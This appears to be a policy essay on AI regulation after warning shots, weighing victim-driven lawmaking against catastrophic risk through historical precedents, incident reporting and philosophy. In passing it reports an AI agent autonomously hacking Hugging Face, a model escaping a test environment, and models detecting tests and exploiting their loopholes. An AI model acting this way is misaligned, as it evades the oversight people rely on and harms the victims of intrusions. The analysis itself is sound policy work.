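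Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on a joint investigation, and its co-founder Clement Delangue called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agent had acted autonomously. Robert Williams spent years suing Detroit and won binding rules from the city, but Hugging Face had no similar reason to keep a dispute going.

There is some evidence against it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* calls this the biggest warning to date and says it attracted very little attention. The victims were public bodies, and the people in the records had much more to lose than Hugging Face did. The comparison isn't exact, because a person directed the attack and the agencies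 were not American.

Australia's promise of an AI regulator after the Medicare breach is a closer comparison. Nearly every Australian uses Medicare, so under the argument, we would expect a quick promise. However, an Australian prime minister normally controls the lower house and can promise a bill with some confidence.

An earlier cyberattack shows how the US government can respond when an attack disrupts daily life. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then stopped pumping fuel to the southeastern states. Drivers queued for petrol and some stations ran out. The Transportation Security Administration, which already had authority over pipelines, issued binding security orders within weeks. Congress took ten months to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and did so shortly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had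 raised fears of more attacks. If an AI agent had attacked a hospital, a health or security agency might similarly have issued orders quickly, and Congress might have passed a law on frontier models much later, if at all.

### Other reasons for the lack of a law

Congress was slow to act on AI bills of every kind in 2026. House committees approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 16 September, members of both parties pressed House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pushing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

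*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills later that month. The Senate can normally pass a bill that quickly only if no member objects, so a few opponents are enough to stop it. The objectors did not represent their whole party, since Republicans had also signed letters to OpenAI and sponsored several of the bills. Those few senators might not have objected if the incident had left a hospital full of patients stranded, but it is hard to know, because senators who oppose regulation in general can also respond to a disaster by proposing money for cybersecurity.

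The White House's position shifted more than once. Bullock dates a marked change in the administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. In June President Donald Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release. Both shifts came before the Hugging Face incident and without a human victim. In September, two months after the incident, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On September 29 he signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the heads of the leading AI companies.

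The voluntary accord may have reduced the pressure for a law, because opponents of legislation could say that the problem was already being dealt with. OpenAI and Anthropic had also pledged to slow down, and OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models. But the administration kept asking for more. Hashim and colleagues report that by December its task force on advanced AI had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

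The simplest explanation for why Congress had not passed a contested law on a new technology by early December is lack of time, which is sufficient without any theory about victims. Only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's announcement, and they included a long recess and the midterm elections. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, nearly four times as long, even though the spill was on television every night and the damage was obvious.

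I do not expect a test of this explanation before 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Introducing a bill a month before that date makes sense mainly as preparation for the next Congress.

### What happened after earlier warning shots

People who work on AI policy call an event like this a warning shot, meaning an incident short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real. A warning shot resembles a focusing event, but it matters for what it reveals about the future and may do little damage itself. Many in the field expect governments to act on catastrophic risk only after a warning shot. Earlier disasters and scares give that expectation mixed support.

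Thalidomide is the usual example of a scandal that produced strict rules. Women took the drug for morning sickness around 1960, and thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, were born with missing or shortened limbs. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Few of the victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, largely over prices, and his bill was in trouble until the scandal helped it pass. The effectiveness requirement only loosely matched the harm, since the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous.

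The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 led to two international conventions within five months. One requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other covers emergency assistance. Fallout had crossed borders, and Swedish workers had detected it before the Soviet government acknowledged the accident, so the source of the fallout and the need for a notification rule were clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts to draft a treaty, and both the Soviet Union and the United States were members. The conventions did not set reactor safety standards, which would have required far more of governments. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top rating on the international scale but produced only a non-binding action plan.

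The ozone layer is the best example of governments acting on a danger without named victims. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Industry resisted for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since helped to phase out 98% of the harmful substances. The treaty protected people who would otherwise have developed skin cancer, though no one could identify them individually. But DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had found profitable substitutes and came to support the treaty. Companies developing frontier AI have no such substitute, and one that slows down may lose its lead.

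Even enormous harm does not always lead to strong rules. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has not joined it.

The closest precedent for the Hugging Face incident is probably the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths. The US regulator still tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and within nine months the industry had founded a body to inspect its own plants. Unlike the July 2026 incident, the meltdown led about 140,000 people to flee their homes, so many Americans could picture themselves as victims, and a regulator already had the power to change the rules without waiting for Congress.

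The second difference seems to me the more important, because the pipeline attack supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 no federal agency had a comparable duty to write safety rules for frontier models. The incident largely met the other conditions that helped in the past. OpenAI had admitted responsibility, so there was no argument about the cause, and a detailed bill was ready. These precedents are a biased sample, though, because writers pick famous cases, and near misses that changed nothing are seldom famous.

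### Whether smaller incidents are enough

Some advocates think nobody needs to die before governments act. Concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and they believe the main obstacle is that busy people have not looked closely at the problem. Anything that draws their attention can help, such as a hack without casualties or a public statement by experts. The advocates also argue that politicians who understand that an AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else will treat it like the threat of war. They say governments grasped the danger of nuclear weapons early, without needing a long series of accidents first.

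The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the weapons did. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a better example, because no victim or incident prompted it. The bill would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors, but it would not restrict anyone. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies.

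*What Makes a Warning Shot?* is more pessimistic. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but the urgency had gone within a month, and Congress's hearing also had to cover quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted on public websites. On 1 July a security firm described the first known ransomware attacks that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, and few people outside the field noticed.

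The essay suggests that the Hugging Face incident may have drawn attention partly because the companies themselves said it mattered. This is plausible, and worrying if true, since a company usually has more to lose than to gain by publicizing its failures. A footnote gives the more ordinary reason that OpenAI's models had shown more serious hacking ability than the models in the other cases. The essay also overstates how completely the earlier warnings failed. If Bullock is right, the Mythos announcement changed attitudes in the White House, even though hardly anyone discussed the escape.

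A steady run of incidents could reduce public concern or increase it. By December there was little sign of concern falling in Congress, where the newest bills were stricter than those of July. The July hack was probably not the only reason. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Companies also disclosed that their agents had breached government websites during tests, and these victims were a little more like the hospital in the August argument.

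## Does regulation led by victims neglect catastrophic risk?

People who worry that victims' stories lead lawmakers to neglect catastrophic risk rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Lawmakers can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. Identified victims draw their attention.
3. Some risks have no identified victim until it is too late to prevent the harm.
4. Those risks therefore get less protection than they deserve.

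Because the last premise uses the word "deserve", assessing it requires judging how large each risk is and how much a rule would reduce it.

### Attention, victims and surprise

Lawmakers have limited time and help. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that American state legislatures, which have led on AI regulation, mostly work without technical advisers or specialist staff. But working on one AI problem need not reduce the time spent on another. California's legislature, for example, passed its laws on catastrophic risk and companion chatbots in the same month. Stix and Maas warn that researchers who compete for policymakers' attention as if it were a fixed quantity may all lose influence, because officials will start to treat them as rival interest groups.

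The evidence that identified victims draw attention is weaker than campaigners tend to assume. In the largest experiments on charity, identifying a victim made almost no difference, and members of Congress wrote letters and bills about the Hugging Face hack although it had hurt nobody. How close a harm feels may matter more than whether it has an identified victim, since a worker can fear losing a job to AI without reading about someone who has already lost one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, while concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

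The third premise is true of some catastrophes. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect very rare disasters: they cannot call an example to mind, their feelings grow numb as the number of victims rises, and the law does too little to deter those who create the risk. Deterrence is weak because a company can lose only what it owns, even if it could cause a trillion dollars of damage.

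*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, CSER's summary of a talk by Wiener, argues that the case for early precaution is strongest when people cannot learn from experience, not merely when they are uncertain. Regulators can accept some uncertainty about a new medicine because they can withdraw it after the first injuries, but they could not withdraw an engineered pandemic. However, many disasters have smaller forerunners, and the July 2026 hack may turn out to be one.

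### How large the risk is

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. In a population of eight billion, those estimates correspond to about 240 million and 30 million expected deaths, respectively. If either estimate is roughly right, the risk deserves far more attention than wrongful arrests do.

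In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should not rely on such estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of other species that built advanced AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact, though nobody has ever seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and even the AI experts in the tournament disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

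A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to show that their estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would greatly overstate the probability of any very rare danger. Yet they calculate that, under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better.

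This argument is strongest against estimates of extinction. SB 53 covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Some cyberattacks and industrial accidents have been that large, so analysts have some records to start from, although AI did not cause those events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. They promise to argue for the second claim later. A reader commenting on the essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. So far, the weakness of the forecasts leaves the fourth premise unproven but does not show that it is false.

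### Asking for evidence first

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wanted rules to rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that lawmakers who set the standard of evidence too high will systematically neglect certain risks. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. There is no data on an unprecedented failure until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the 1986 flight that killed its crew. Companies also hold much of the evidence and decide what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats against some users, and the company never published a report explaining why.

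Casper and colleagues compare today's demands for evidence in AI policy with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare this statement with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047 for its emphasis on hypothetical risks. They also note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to AI companies, which the article did not disclose.

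The tobacco comparison shows how an industry can exploit doubt, but it does not show that doubt about AI catastrophe is equally unreasonable. By 1965 the evidence on smoking was strong, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that cigarettes caused lung cancer. Smoking was also already killing people in great numbers, though hardly any of them could prove that cigarettes had caused their own cancer, so tobacco is a closer precedent for biased hiring software than for an engineered pandemic. Discrimination by AI has met the same demand for proof. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of it.

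Their solution distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, and are comparable to requiring nutrition labels on food. A lack of evidence can be a fair reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because the records, tests and reports they require supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, from registering models to protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States one. California has since introduced several of them through SB 53.

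They consider the cost of extra paperwork negligible compared with the risks. This view is easier to accept for an AI company with $500 million in revenue than for the employers and landlords covered by Colorado's 2024 act. The act's impact assessments were process rules, and complaints about their cost helped to end the requirement.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible. A duty to report incidents probably qualifies, because the reports would also reveal fraud, privacy breaches and unsafe chatbots. Stix and Maas call a measure that people support for different reasons an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. The two sides still disagree about rules such as SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The size of the risk matters a great deal for such a rule, because it could stop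 people from using something valuable.

### Present victims and future ones

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the linguist Emily Bender think that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention from people whom AI is harming now. They also think it suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than the pay of the workers who label their data. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also complains that richer countries are discussing extinction when disinformation has already done serious damage in poorer ones.

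Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity reduce concern about its present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets of headlines would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was, and how much it would matter.

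The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value corrects for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
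| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would matter | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger sample a few weeks later did not show it. In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

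*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiment that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiment makes it unlikely that warnings about extinction reduce people's sympathy for present victims, but it does not measure how legislators or funders divide their time. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose a subject for the hearing. Participants also saw the headlines only once, and a year of coverage might affect them differently.

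The four-premise argument depends on the opposite effect, in which stories about present victims reduce concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's article does not estimate that effect.

### What lawmakers learn from a case

Cases show how harm happens in practice. Laboratory tests can measure how often software confuses two faces, but they would not have revealed the flawed lineup in Robert Williams's case. Detroit could write useful rules about lineups because his lawyers had reconstructed the investigation.

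Cases can also get a hearing for people whom experts overlook. Casper and colleagues point out that AI researchers are disproportionately White and Asian, English-speaking men, so they may not think to test for harms that fall on others. The Dutch parents had far less influence over the tax authority than the politicians who wanted tougher enforcement. But publicity doesn't reliably make up for a lack of influence, because most people who suffer a small or hidden harm never find a lawyer or a reporter.

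Finally, someone with a proven injury can sometimes win enforceable rules when no agency will act, as Robert Williams did in Detroit.

These are good reasons to keep learning from victims, even for people who care most about catastrophe. The detective who treated a computer's suggestion as proof made a mistake that a power-grid operator or a military officer could also make. But officials can learn from a case only after a failure has occurred, and the first catastrophe may come from a kind of failure that has no earlier victims to learn from.

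### Whether identified people may count for more

Suppose a government can either save one known person from certain death or remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of five million people. The second choice would save five lives on average. Most economists would choose it, but some philosophers think the known person has a stronger claim.

People who favor saving one known person over protecting five million people from a tiny risk often start from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add many small complaints together to outweigh a large one. The known person faces certain death, so their complaint is stronger than that of anyone who faces only the tiny risk. Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical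 Loss*, gives a different reason for the same preference, which is that we owe justifications to actual people. We know that the dying person exists, but we do not know that the small risk will ever kill anyone, so there may be no victim to whom we owe a justification.

Critics reply that it should not matter so much whether we know who will be harmed. If exactly five of the five million will die, but nobody knows which five, a contractualist who discounts each complaint by its probability must still save the one known person and let the five die. *If Contractualism Then AMF* calls this the "statistical lives problem". The philosopher Tomi Francis considers such a strong preference for identified people implausible, and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that very many people will suffer serious harm, even if a few other people will then certainly suffer the same harm.

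Zameska may have an answer to the example of the five deaths, since we would know that five actual people were going to die. That answer does not extend to an AI catastrophe, which may never happen. Francis's conclusion fits catastrophic risk much better, because such a risk is a small or unknown chance of harm to a great many people at once.

The philosophical dispute matters less for AI rules than it first appears, because most rules protect people nobody can yet identify. Detroit paid Robert Williams, but its new lineup rules protect other people. A special duty to identified people is therefore a good argument for compensating Williams, but a much weaker one for prioritizing the regulation of false matches over that of catastrophic risks. On Zameska's view, false matches might still have some priority, since another one will almost certainly harm somebody.

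### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines and so has no reason to punish anyone. NASA staff remove names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use a report against the person who sent it.

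Wei and Heim write that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had shown. Near misses are useful partly because they are common. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a regulator that counted only major harms would have missed nearly all the incidents. These figures show that a reporting system can collect a lot of information, but they do not measure how many crashes it has prevented.

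An attempt to set up a similar system for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

AI companies might be just as reluctant to file reports. They compete fiercely, dislike sharing technical details, and lack the unions that help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Aviation also gives pilots who report mistakes some protection against losing their licences, an incentive that wouldn't work for AI engineers because they don't have licences. Removing names from reports would also give less protection, because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one had sent a report.

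The law could make reporting compulsory, but most of SB 53's categories and the EU's definition of a serious incident cover only events that have caused harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short list of events that companies would always have to report, including a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The list is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

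Gomez and colleagues tested a set of eight criteria, including this list, on ten real incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents called for an international response and two for a lesser alert. The criteria excluded the other three, one of which was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin that Gomez and colleagues label a near miss. A definition can therefore exclude a near miss even when the people who wrote it meant to cover such cases.

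### Adverse event reporting in medicine

American drug companies must report serious side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. The agency searches these reports for patterns that trials were too small to reveal. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of finding no case. Once a million people have taken the drug, there should be about 100 cases.

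Gailmard and colleagues credit such systems with helping regulators identify unsafe products and order recalls, but note that voluntary ones miss many events. Some of the best evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour comes from computer security. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches of it even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

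Medicine developed these safeguards after drugs had harmed people. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had never tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress also required companies to report adverse reactions.

A similar system for AI could detect harm from medical software or chatbots, where many people use the same product and some get hurt. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because it relies on repeated injuries and the first event might be the worst. AI products are also harder to track than pills, because other companies adapt a general-purpose model for their own uses and its developer may never learn what happened to their customers.

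Some harms also have no single event to report. A chatbot might slightly worsen the mental health of many users without causing an identifiable crisis. For these harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest a method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some losses and raises the alarm when they exceed a set level. Similarly, if one chatbot user in 1,000 normally showed signs of delusion and the figure rose to two after an update, the company would have to report the change. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures on overlapping but different problems, so a regulator could not compare the figures.

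### Duties that begin with a test result

A law can also base a developer's duties on what its model can do. Before release, the developer tests whether the model could, for instance, help a beginner make a biological weapon. If it could, the developer must add safeguards, tighten security or delay the release. These duties apply even if nobody has been injured, and developers of harmless models avoid most of the cost.

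*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. That year, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most of these measures were voluntary. We cannot tell whether the safeguards stopped an attack, because nobody knows who would have attempted one.

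Testing an AI model differs from testing a drug because a model may behave differently after release, whereas a drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a model might pass a test and still be dangerous after release. A duty that depends on test results is only as reliable as the tests, so lawmakers who rely on one also need some way to check how models behave in use, such as incident reports.

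### Rules written before the crisis

Legislators can prepare for a disaster by drafting the rules they would want after it. Specialists can settle the definitions, powers and costs before Kingdon's policy window opens, while there is time to argue about them. One group of researchers has called for a "blueprint" that would match possible policies to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues find the idea sensible but too vague, because it includes no criterion for when the work would be complete.

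History offers some support for drafting laws before a crisis. A bill to strengthen American drug law was introduced in Congress in 1933, four years before the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths helped it pass. Kefauver's drug bill was also already pending when the thalidomide scandal broke. But nobody has counted the drafts that were never followed by a crisis, so these examples do not show how often preparation works.

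A prepared bill may also fit the disaster poorly, as Kefauver's did. A mismatch is more likely with AI, because the technology can change substantially between the first draft and the vote. A bill written in 2023 about chatbots giving dangerous advice would have been of little use after the Hugging Face hack.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend laws with regular reviews, expiry dates and an agency that can update the definitions. California has amended its data breach law several times, for example to cover biometric data such as fingerprints, but legislators had to pass each amendment. An agency that already had the power to change the rules could move faster, as the Transportation Security Administration did after the Colonial Pipeline attack.
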